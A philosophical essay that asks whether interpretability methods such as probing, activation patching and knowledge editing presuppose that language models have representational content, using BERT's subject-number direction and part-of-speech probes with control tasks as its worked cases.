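# Whether probing and knowledge editing in language models presuppose representational content

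## What it means to say that a language model knows something

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what happens inside them as they turn input into output. Researchers in the field often describe their findings in words people use for minds, saying that a model "knows" a fact, "represents" the board in a game, or holds a "belief" that researchers can edit. Such a description may mean that the network has internal states that can be true or false. It may also mean that the network has a subject, someone or something that does the knowing. Or it may be shorthand for how numbers in the network affect one another.

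Researchers have not been very careful about which of these they mean. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, find that many studies follow a standard from 2019, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model can answer Berlin there and then Hamburg when the sentence reads "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __". The model still knows the capital by this standard, though a teacher would hesitate to say the same of a pupil who gave both answers.

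### One prompt on its way through a network

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. (Real tokens are often shorter than words, but it does no harm here to treat each word as one token, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, do with a similar prompt about New Orleans.) The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at "Tower" can come to reflect the word "Eiffel" before it. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there. If $h_\ell$ stands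 for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it this way in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leaving out a rescaling step. The network computes its prediction from the last layer's vector at the last position, here the word "in". A good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To produce longer text, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

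The vectors are the model's activations. They exist only while the network processes a prompt, and they differ from one prompt to the next. The weights are the numbers inside the layers that determine how each vector turns into the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next in a passage. After training, they stay the same for every prompt. A sleeping person still knows where the Eiffel Tower is. If an idle model knows it too, that must be because of its weights, since an idle model has no activations. Experiments on activations therefore detect something more like the recall of a fact than its storage.

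### Probing, patching and editing

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. They might collect the activations the model produces when processing the names of several hundred landmarks, label each with the landmark's city, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the right cities for landmarks that were not in its training data, the city is decodable from the activations.

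Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and measures how the output changes. Researchers could run "The Colosseum is in", store the vector at "Colosseum" in some layer, and substitute it for the vector at "Tower" when the network processes the Eiffel Tower prompt. If probability moves from "Paris" to "Rome", something in that vector affects the answer.

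Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact and, ideally, leaves unrelated answers alone. One method, ROME, adds a matrix computed for the edit to a single weight matrix in one MLP. After a successful edit, the model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still place the Louvre in Paris.

### Four claims behind one sentence

Suppose a researcher concludes from such experiments that the model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Call this fact *p*. The researcher could be claiming any of the following:

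1. Decodability: information about *p* can be decoded from the model's activations.
2. Use: that information affects the model's output.
3. Content: some state inside the model has the content *p*, so that the state is correct if the tower is in Paris and mistaken if it is not.
4. Subject: there is a subject that believes or knows *p*.

Decodability is the weakest sense of knowing, and even it requires more than one prompt. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a single activation carries no information by itself. Information in the technical sense measures how much learning the value of one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and learning a value that never varies reduces no uncertainty. The vector at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" therefore carries information about Paris only as part of a pattern in which landmarks in other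 cities produce different vectors.

A network can carry information that it never uses, so showing that it encodes something does not establish that it uses it. Barez and colleagues say that a probe can support the conclusion "*P* is encoded" but not "the model uses *P*", because an activation may hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. For example, a probe might recover the number of letters in the name from the vector at "Tower", but the answer "Paris" need not depend on that number.

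Patching comes closer to testing the use claim, but the example above can mislead because Paris and Rome are both capitals. If the vector held only the country and later layers went from the country to its capital, the network would respond to the swap in the same way, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had used information about the city. A landmark in Milan would expose the mistake, because such a network would answer Rome. Swapping a whole vector swaps everything in which the two landmarks differ. Testing the use claim requires changing only what the vector carries about the city, which Harding treats as one of the two main obstacles to a precise test of use.

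The content claim adds the possibility of error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right. The natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its states carry exactly as much information about location as anyone else's, since each location still produces its own distinctive state, so measuring that information would not reveal the error.

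Suppose a network responds to "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the kind of internal state that Roman landmarks usually produce, and then outputs "Rome". We can describe this entirely by what caused the state and what the state caused. No step has gone wrong in that description, because the network carried out every multiplication as its weights specify. Calling the state itself mistaken means holding that its function is to track where the tower is, and that it failed to do so.

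Correlation alone also leaves open which content the state has. In an ordinary model, the state at "Tower" correlates with the tower's being in Paris, with its being in France, and with the tendency of texts about the Eiffel Tower to mention Paris. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in bad light sometimes sets off the "dog" state, correlation alone cannot show whether the state means "dog" and is wrong, or means "dog or dimly lit horse" and is right. Similarly, if France moved the tower to Lyon overnight, a state about the tower's location would become false, while a state about what existing texts tend to say would remain true. A probe and a patching experiment on the unchanged network would give the same results on either reading. Choosing between them requires a theory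 of content, an account of what makes a state be about one thing and not another.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representational state from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, here a vector or a pattern of vectors. The content is what the state is about or what it has to be true to. Only vehicles take part in the model's computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes for a direction in activation space and sometimes for a thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Confusing the two is easy, and it hides a step in the argument, because a patching experiment can show which vector matters without showing what that vector is about.

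Accounts of representation differ on whether content implies use. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. Baker and colleagues describe a looser practice, in which a state counts as a representation if its information is relevant to the system's goals or is in a format that later stages could easily read, whether or not they do. On this view, a state could have content without being used. The four claims therefore form a strict ladder only if content is meant to explain behaviour, which is what researchers usually want it to do.

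The subject claim is stronger still, because a part of a system can have contentful states that the whole does not share. Neuroscientists hold that cells in the primary visual cortex represent edges at particular places in the visual field, but the person typically has no beliefs about those edges. Such states are called subpersonal because they belong to parts, whereas beliefs belong to the subject, the whole that acts and speaks. Suppose that a vector in a model's middle layer has the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but that after further training the model places the tower in Rome in every conversation and books flights to Italy for people who want to climb it. The model would contain a state with the content that the tower is in Paris, but nothing in its behavior would suggest that the model as a whole believes this.

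Much of the argument about whether language models "really" know things conflates these claims. Herrmann and Levinstein respond to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model knows nothing because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. They reply that the goal of a process does not determine the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about many things. This reply seems right, and it leaves open the possibility that the content claim is true, but it gives much less support to the subject claim. Herrmann and Levinstein also hold that if researchers find an internal marker of truth and falsehood that the model uses in choosing its output, it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the model. Moving from the content claim to the subject claim in this way requires a theory of belief.

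### Information, belief and knowledge

Even if a language model is the kind of thing that can know, believing something differs from knowing it. Fierro and colleagues give the example of Mary, who believes that the capital of Germany is Hamburg but cannot know it, because it is false. They adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Four of them include truth. The fifth treats knowledge as a basic notion that cannot be defined in terms of belief, and makes truth relative to the knower. In their survey of 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions.

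A model can believe something false, but a single good answer may not be enough for belief. On the simplest definition Fierro and colleagues offer, a model believes *p* if it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives, as when it scores "Paris" far above "Lyon" and "Rome" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. On a stricter definition, the model must also believe everything that follows from *p*, such as that the tower is in France, and nothing that contradicts it. Read literally, this is too strict even for people, who do not believe every consequence of their beliefs. A weaker and more usable standard is that the model probably believes the relevant consequences.

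Information differs from both. Someone wearing prism glasses has plenty of information about where an object is but reaches for the wrong place. A model that swapped Paris and Rome in every answer would carry as much information about where landmarks in those two cities are as a model that answered every question correctly.

The name "knowledge editing" is therefore a little misleading. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome cannot give a model knowledge, because the tower is not in Rome. At most, it gives the model, considered as a subject, a false belief. Fierro and colleagues also notice that researchers hold the new answer to a higher standard than the old one. Studies credit a model with the original fact if it completes a prompt correctly, but they count an edit as successful only if the model also gives the new answer when the prompt is paraphrased.

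### "Representation" as a name for activations

In machine learning, the word "representation" often just means an activation. Baker and colleagues describe the most permissive version of this usage, in which any state that carries information about something represents it. By that standard, a hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage lets engineers compare and improve internal encodings without first settling a philosophical dispute, and Landau and Keren defend it on those grounds.

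Someone who calls the vector at "Tower" a representation in this sense claims only that it is an internal state that depends on the input, which leaves open whether it has content. Williams and colleagues suspect that even this use of the word is not quite neutral, and that engineers chose it because they assume these states encode something the network can use. That may well be why engineers chose the word, but the label is no evidence that their assumption is true.

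### What "presuppose" can mean

An experiment can presuppose representational content in three ways, and an argument that it does so in one way may not bear on the other two.

- In the procedure: nobody could run the experiment without assuming content.
- In the result: nobody could state what the experiment found without ascribing content.
- In the explanation: the account that researchers draw from the result fails if there is no content.

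To train the landmark probe, researchers need activations and a list of landmarks with their cities. The list has content, but the researchers supply it, and the training would run the same way whatever the activations were about, or if they were about nothing. Researchers may have looked for the city in the activations because they expected to find stored knowledge there, but that expectation is not part of the procedure.

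Researchers also stay neutral on whether the model's states have content when they report that the probe predicted the correct city for nine in ten held-out landmarks. But they presuppose content if they report that the model internally places a landmark in the wrong city, because only a state with content can be wrong.

Explanations are a harder case. "The model answered 'Rome' because it had the tower's location wrong" seems to need content. Someone could try to replace it with "the model answered 'Rome' because the vector at 'Tower' was of the kind that leads to 'Rome'". If the replacement explains everything the original did, the original only appeared to presuppose content. If it leaves something out, such as why the same vector also leads the model to recommend Italian trains, the defender of content has an argument, though a longer causal explanation might account for that too.

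Harding argues that explanations of this type presuppose representation. Her example is a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", supposedly because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. To judge whether that explanation is true, we need an account of what it would be for a model to represent a word as a verb. The explanation needs the concept of representation to be true or false at all, but it could still be false because nothing in the network fits that concept. Harding finds it compelling that current models do represent linguistic properties, though she allows that all talk of models representing language may be misleading.

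## Three readings of a model's internal states

Harding says that models represent linguistic properties, and the strength of her claim depends on what "represent" means. Philosophers have argued for decades over the same word in debates about brains, and most of their positions fall under three readings. On the representational reading, some internal states have content, and that content explains what the model does. On the functional reading, a full description of a state covers its causes and effects and includes no truth conditions. On the deflationary reading, the states are real parts of the network, but researchers assign them content because it helps with explanation. Supporters of all three readings can accept the same measurements, so the readings are easier to compare on a single case that researchers have measured well.

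### Turning a singular subject into a plural one

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the author is" and "the authors are". Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for the internal state behind this agreement in BERT, an older language model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire __ happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". The noun nearest the blank, "teachers", is plural, so a model that matched the verb to that noun would wrongly give "are" the higher probability.

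To find the state, they trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural subjects using BERT's activations at the subject's position. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and its weights define a direction in activation space, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. They then removed that direction from the vectors, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure to get up to eight directions at right angles to each other, in a space of 768 dimensions. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are these directions and $\lambda_j$ is how far a vector $h$ extends along $b_j$, the intervention replaces $h$ with

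$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the vector's component along these directions, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. The main results use eight directions and $\alpha = 5$, which had the largest effect. This setting reverses the component and makes it four times as large, perhaps larger than ordinary sentences ever produce, but smaller values gave weaker results of the same kind.

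When the intervention was applied at every position in layer 8 of 12, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7 percent to 15.4 percent. If the intervention had only destroyed information, accuracy would have fallen to near 50 percent. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions of those words, whereas the same operation along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about 53 times worse. Twenty-five other BERT models, trained from different random starting points, behaved similarly. Calling the intervention's eight directions collectively "the number direction" is a harmless simplification.

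### Content as what explains success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea developed a version of the representational reading in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that suits trained networks well. He starts from a task, an outcome that a system produces across varied circumstances and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. The system produces the outcome now partly because producing it worked before. Shea then looks for internal states that carry information that helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. A state's content is what that information is about. The information can come from a correlation, as smoke correlates with fire, or from a shared structure, as a map shares the layout of a city.

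Training stabilised the outcome of BERT giving "is" a high probability after singular subjects. The number direction correlates with the number of the subject, and that correlation helps to explain how BERT chooses the right verb when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. The direction presumably correlates with other things, such as whether the subject ends in "s", but a final "s" would not explain why a model predicts "are" after "the children". So on Shea's account the state has the content that the subject is singular, and it misrepresents the subject if the vector lies on the singular side when the subject is plural. The account can also distinguish grammatical number from the number of things in the world. A pair of scissors is one object, but texts use "the scissors are", and training rewards a model for predicting the words in texts.

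An experiment could show that the content ascribed to a model's internal state is wrong. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reports on networks of BERT's general type that learned to change the tense of sentences. In the training examples, the verb agreed with both the subject and the most recent noun. On new sentences where the two nouns differed in number, such as "My newt near the elephants ran", the networks favoured agreement with the most recent noun. A probe could predict the subject's number perfectly from such a network's activations on the training sentences, even though "the subject is singular" would be the wrong content to ascribe to them.

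### Representation or table look-up

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations drive at least some of what language models do. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

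Unlike Shea, Yetman does not require success for representation. Someone who navigates Toronto with a good map but always holds it the wrong way round will reliably get lost, yet it would be odd to conclude that they have no map. For the same reason, Yetman does not adopt Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible.

The rival explanation Yetman considers is that a model works like a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs. A table can return only what has been put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. If a language model were just an enormous table, possibly with some randomness in which entry it returned, it would not need a state that stood for a subject's grammatical number. The test is therefore whether models can handle inputs unlike any in their training data.

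One of Yetman's two main examples is a network that made legal Othello moves in parts of the game left out of its training data. In the other, Patel and Pavlick showed a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 percent of the time. They then remapped the names so that each code had a different name but the colours kept their relative positions. The model is unlikely to have seen those pairings in training, yet it scored 36 percent. With randomly shuffled names it scored 13 percent. Memorised pairs would not explain why the model did as well with the remapped names as with the normal ones.

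This seems enough to rule out a plain table in these cases, but it is less clear that whatever remains must be representation. Some critics compare language models to "fuzzy" tables, which group similar inputs and give them similar outputs. A translation program that grouped words by pairs of letters could translate an unseen word, "kitty", as *chaton* because it looks like "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups plausibly represent features of the input. That may be so, but it makes the conclusion weaker, since most people mean much more by representing something than sorting words by their letters.

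Yetman also grants that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. A driver may reach a school from an unfamiliar street by consulting a map, or by taking every right turn out of habit. Interventions, such as those on the number direction, are better evidence. Hao and Linzen found this direction using one set of sentences and used it to reverse the number of verbs in another. If BERT stored each sentence separately with its verb, there would be no reason to expect the same few directions to work in all of them. Yetman does not address what determines a representation's content, and stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text. The argument supports the existence of internal stand-ins, but determining what they stand in for requires a theory like Shea's.

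### What content adds to a cause

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey poses the "job description" challenge, which is to say what job a state does that makes it a representation and not just a cause. A standard test case is the governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms on a spinning shaft. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, and the mechanism depends on it. Yet one can explain everything the arms do in terms of the arms, valve and steam, without calling the angle a representation.

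Philosophers disagree about whether the angle represents the speed. Ramsey thinks it does not, and he similarly regards the internal states of neural networks as "mere causal relays". He worries that if every such relay counts as a representation, nearly everything does. He does accept some simple representations. His example is a toy car that gets through a curved tunnel because a rudder follows a groove with the tunnel's shape. Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* mentions a critic's complaint that by this standard a key represents a lock.

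On the functional reading, the number direction is a causal link between inputs and outputs. Words like "author" push the vector to one side, and a vector on that side makes "is" more probable. This description gives the state no content that could be true or false of the sentence. The reading is easy to confuse with theories on which a state's causal role *determines* its content. Someone who holds such a theory might say that the state means "singular" because singular nouns produce it and it makes singular verbs more probable. That person ascribes content to the state and so accepts the representational reading, whereas a defender of the functional reading cites the same causes and effects without ascribing any content.

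A particular functional description can easily be false. This one would have been false if reversing the direction had not changed the verbs. To refute the functional reading in general, one would have to find something about the model's behaviour that no functional description explains.

Defenders of content usually point to patterns of success and failure. Shea holds that correct representation explains successful behaviour and incorrect representation explains failure. If BERT predicts "are" after "The author that the teachers admire", one might say it did so because it misrepresented the singular subject as plural. This explanation would cover many sentences whose computations have little else in common.

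It is possible to check how much work the content does here. Let $N$ be the actual number of the subject, $S$ the side of the number direction on which the vector lies, and $V$ the number of the verb that BERT prefers. Each is either singular or plural. BERT gets the verb right in two kinds of case, so

$$P(V = N) = P(S = N,\; V = S) + P(S \neq N,\; V \neq S).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the state matches the subject in 95 percent of sentences, and that the later layers follow the state 95 percent of the time whether it matches or not. BERT then gets the verb right in 90.5 percent of sentences. In 90.25 percent, the state matches the subject and the later layers follow it. In the other 0.25 percent, the state doesn't match and the later layers don't follow it, so the verb is right by accident. A correct state therefore explains success only in combination with how the network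 uses it, as the example of the map held the wrong way round also shows.

A defender of the functional reading can write the same equation. "$S = N$" need only mean that the subject is singular and the vector lies on the side where it usually lies for singular subjects, or the equivalent for plurals. Researchers can measure both without supposing that the vector is true or false. But the defender must also refer to something outside the network. A list of BERT's multiplications explains why it answered "is" on one occasion, but not why its answers tend to be right across thousands of sentences, because being right is a relation to the subject. The appeal to success therefore works against a functional description that includes only activations and weights, but has much less force against one that also includes what those activations correlate with.

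Another argument for content is that it can unify explanations. Shea's example, which Yetman also uses, is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A purely physical account would explain each success differently, while a representation of the feeder's location explains them all. Similarly, if BERT represents the subject as plural, one might expect the same state to affect "has" and "have", or "herself" and "themselves". Hao and Linzen tested only "is" and "are", so their experiment does not show whether it does. But even if the state does affect these other words, we could predict the same effects by describing it only as a state that plural subjects produce and that later layers use wherever a word depends on the subject's number.

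The only thing left for content to add is a standard of correctness, by which a vector on the wrong side *ought* to have been on the other. On Shea's account, the standard comes from training, which kept this kind of state because it led to the right verbs when it matched the subject. This explains why BERT has a number direction at all. Someone interested only in how the finished network works can treat the same facts as part of the network's history. The two sides would then disagree about what needs explaining, and further experiments reversing the number direction would not settle that.

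### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks both sides are partly right. In her *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she reduces her position to three claims. The first is that treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The second is that a state does not have its content essentially, so a state of the same kind could have had different content or none. The third is that people always attribute content for practical reasons, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

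Egan explains the view with an adding machine. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into numerals, which are the vehicles. Another mapping assigns numbers to the numerals. When the machine is in the states assigned to 2 and 3, it goes into the state assigned to 5. The states cause one another whether or not anyone supplies the second mapping. She holds that in cognitive science, the theory proper describes the vehicles, the computations over them, and their correlations with the environment, and that statements about what the vehicles mean are a "gloss" on the theory.

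Her main reason is that nothing in nature seems to give an internal state a single content. A frog's tongue shoots out when a certain internal state occurs, and that state could mean *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment may choose *fly*, while someone who studies how its eyes work may choose *small dark moving thing*. Evidence still limits the choice, since nobody could justify saying that a state represents stock prices if it does not track the market. If a theorist chooses *fly*, the state misrepresents when it occurs without a fly, but only relative to that choice.

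In BERT's top three layers, reversing directions found at the subject's position had no effect on the verbs. Hao and Linzen therefore trained new probes at the position of the missing verb, and reversing those directions in layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6 percent. A state at that position could mean "the subject is singular", but it could just as well mean "put a singular verb here", which is an instruction and cannot be true or false. Egan would choose between these readings based on whether one is explaining how BERT parses sentences or how it produces words.

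Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that our inability to say exactly what a state represents does not show that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. Some candidate contents fit a mechanism better than others. With BERT, researchers could try sentences such as "The author must __ happy", where the verb is "be" for both singular and plural subjects. If the state at the blank still differed between singular and plural subjects, "the subject is singular" would fit it better than an instruction about the verb. Egan can accept that tests like this rule out some candidates. To refute her, a realist would have to show that facts about the network and its training always leave exactly one candidate, regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

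Orlandi also asks why the deflationist's mappings work so well, and answers that the system really has states with content. The equation above suggests another answer, that a gloss ascribing "singular subject" to the vector works because the vector correlates with the subject's number and affects the verb. Egan and her critics disagree about whether that already amounts to content.

In response to Ramsey's challenge, Egan accepts that vehicles without an assigned content would be mere causal relays, but denies that this is a fault in the theory. Biochemistry explained life without a vital force, though some people felt that the explanation had left out life itself. Egan argues that if science is to explain representation, its explanation must likewise stop using that notion at some point. Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, replies that an explanation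 restricted to causes would not mention content anyway, so the absence of content is not a discovery and gives no reason to think content less real than causes. That seems right, and it applies equally to the functional reading. Explaining BERT's verbs without content shows that the explanation doesn't need content, but not that BERT has none.

### Can one find the vehicles without the content?

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. Neuroscientists have to discover which features of brain activity are vehicles. They look for a signal that correlates with some variable, provisionally take it to represent that variable, and then revise their view of the signal, its content and its function together. They may begin by counting how often a cell fires and end up studying the timing of its spikes,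 or a whole population of cells. If ascribing content is this central to finding the vehicles, Mace and Roskies argue, placing it outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre. They suspect that Egan's position will collapse into either pragmatism or robust realism about both vehicles and content.

The search for BERT's number direction went much as they describe, starting with sentences labelled singular and plural. When the directions from the subject's position stopped working in the upper layers, Hao and Linzen kept the hypothesis that BERT encodes subject number and looked elsewhere for the vehicle. They also tried subspaces of two, four and eight dimensions and focused on the one that affected agreement most. It is not obvious that anything in the network determines whether "the" vehicle has four dimensions or eight.

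Egan had already answered a similar argument from the philosopher William Bechtel, about rat brain cells that fire when the animal is in a particular place. She agrees that ascribing content guides the search for mechanisms, but calls this role heuristic and the content a placeholder for an unfinished theory. Once researchers know which conditions make the cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour, saying that it "represents" a place adds nothing of theoretical importance. When a reader of her précis insisted that content comes first, Egan replied that theorists do describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but need not explain it in those terms. They can test which properties a state tracks without presupposing an interpretation of it.

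For BERT this answer mostly works. As with the landmark probe, the researchers supplied the labels, but once the probes had produced the eight directions, reversing them changed the verbs without further use of the labels. But Mace and Roskies are right about the word "vehicle", because on Egan's own account a causal structure counts as a representational vehicle only when someone assigns it content. She can therefore be a realist only about the causal structure, which is enough for deflationism. It does mean that when interpretability researchers report having found "the representation of number", the network constrains but does not fully determine where that representation begins and ends.

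### Where representation begins

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a different difficulty, about how a system comes to have representations in the first place. She distinguishes three things that people may mean by the word:

- Natural information is reliable correlation, as between a tree's rings and its age.
- A statistical encoding is a state that compresses regularities in data. Wu's examples include the activations and weight matrices of neural networks.
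- A content-manipulable representation is directed at some target, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong. The error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just in the eyes of an observer.

Wu argues that the major theories of mind cannot explain how the third kind first arises, because each relies on a concept that already describes a system with representations. Her targets include teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what natural selection favoured it for. Wu grants that selection itself presupposes no content. But she objects that the theory applies only to states that a larger system already uses to guide its behaviour in the right way, and the theory was supposed to explain where that use came from. She makes a similar complaint about Shea, whose account requires a suitable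 architecture around the vehicle.

The complaint is less convincing for a network whose whole history researchers could inspect. Before training, BERT's weights are random, and its activations don't affect its outputs in any useful way. Training gradually strengthens the effects that lead to correct words. Someone with Shea's view can say that content appears during this process, and that the early effects had no more content than the movements of a steam governor. Wu would ask why a causal role that training has stabilised should count as representing anything. That is a fair question, and answering it requires a defence of Shea's theory of content, but it does not identify a stage of training at which BERT already needed representations.

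Interpretability researchers can keep working as before whether or not Wu is right, because training a probe or reversing a direction requires no account of how representation began. Wu says the theories she criticises may be perfectly good at explaining content in systems that already have it. Her argument matters more to someone who infers from a successful intervention that training has turned a statistical encoding into a content-manipulable representation. Wu does not claim that language models lack such representations. She expects a system that has them to follow content rather than statistics when the two diverge, and she cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models failed to do so. Those results may not hold for newer models. The test is also hard to apply to grammatical number, because grammatical number is itself a regularity in text.

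Wu's requirement that the system register its own errors is easier to test. Hao and Linzen tested BERT on "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Reversing the vector at "author" had no effect on BERT's choice between "is" and "are", and neither did reversing the vectors at both "author" and "admires". Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT had spread the information over several positions. Intact copies elsewhere would produce the right verb without any step that compared them, so these results aren't evidence that BERT registered an error. To show that BERT meets Wu's requirement, researchers would have to find a state that responds to the mismatch between the reversed and intact copies.

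## Part-of-speech probes and the difference between carrying and using information

The experiments that reverse a direction inside BERT grew out of a simpler practice. In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes on language models to see what the models had learned about grammar, often without testing whether the models used that information. Many probes tested for parts of speech, because linguists had already tagged large collections of text by hand and the right tag often depends on context. For example, "walk" is a verb in "they walk" and a noun in "a long walk". If a network's activations separated the two uses, the network seemed to have learned some grammar from raw text.

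### How the probes worked

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, followed the usual procedure. They studied ELMo, a slightly older network than BERT that also uses the words on both sides of each position. Their text came from the Penn Treebank, in which annotators had given every word one of 45 tags. ELMo processed about 40,000 sentences with its weights frozen, so nothing in the experiment changed the network, and produced a vector $h$ for each word at each layer. A linear probe then computed a probability for every tag,

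$$q(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

and training adjusted $A$ and $b$ to make the annotators' tags more probable. On sentences kept out of the training data, the probe's most probable tag matched the annotators' tag for 97.2 percent of words.

As with the landmark probe, the content comes from the people who supplied the labels. The probe handles the tags only as the numbers 1 to 45. In the phrase "Pizza rental equipment", the annotators tagged "rental" as an adjective, while the linear probes tended to label it a noun. Hewitt and Liang count that as an error, though "noun" is defensible. Either way, the error is a disagreement between a probe and some annotators, and it doesn't show that any state in ELMo misrepresents "rental".

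### Why a good probe guarantees information

Let $Z$ be the tag of a randomly chosen word. Its entropy $H(Z)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the tag is before anyone looks at the vector, and $H(Z \mid h)$ measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The information that the vectors carry about the tag is the difference:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

Calculating $H(Z \mid h)$ directly would require the true probability $p(z \mid h)$ of each tag given each vector, which nobody has. But a probe provides an upper bound. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(z \mid h)$ for the correct tag, and that average splits into two parts:

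$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Z \mid h)] = H(Z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least $H(Z \mid h)$.

Suppose half the words in a sample are nouns and half are verbs, so that $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits on new words. Then at most 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the tag remain, so the vectors must carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it. This assumes that the test sample is large enough to estimate the average loss. A better probe could raise this minimum. We can't conclude anything from a bad probe, because the information might be there in a form that the probe can't extract.

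Harding uses this bound to make her information condition testable. On her account, a pattern of activations carries information about a property if and only if researchers can find a probe for it with a low enough loss. This condition is easy to meet for parts of speech because the text itself carries information about them, and a network that preserves most of the text preserves most of that information. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained context layers with untrained ones, a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy.

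### Control tasks

To find out how much of this accuracy came from the probe itself, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. They then trained new probes to predict the random tags, which a probe can do only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

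| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but much more accurate on random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo organises grammar. On ELMo's second layer, a linear probe was 96.6 percent accurate, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Probes may do well on the first layer partly because they can identify the word more easily there.

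Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But a probe with low selectivity also proves that the vectors carry information about the tags. The bound holds however the probe works, and a word's identity is itself information about its tag. So "genuinely" must describe the format of the information, meaning roughly that a simple probe can extract the tag without a memorised list of words.

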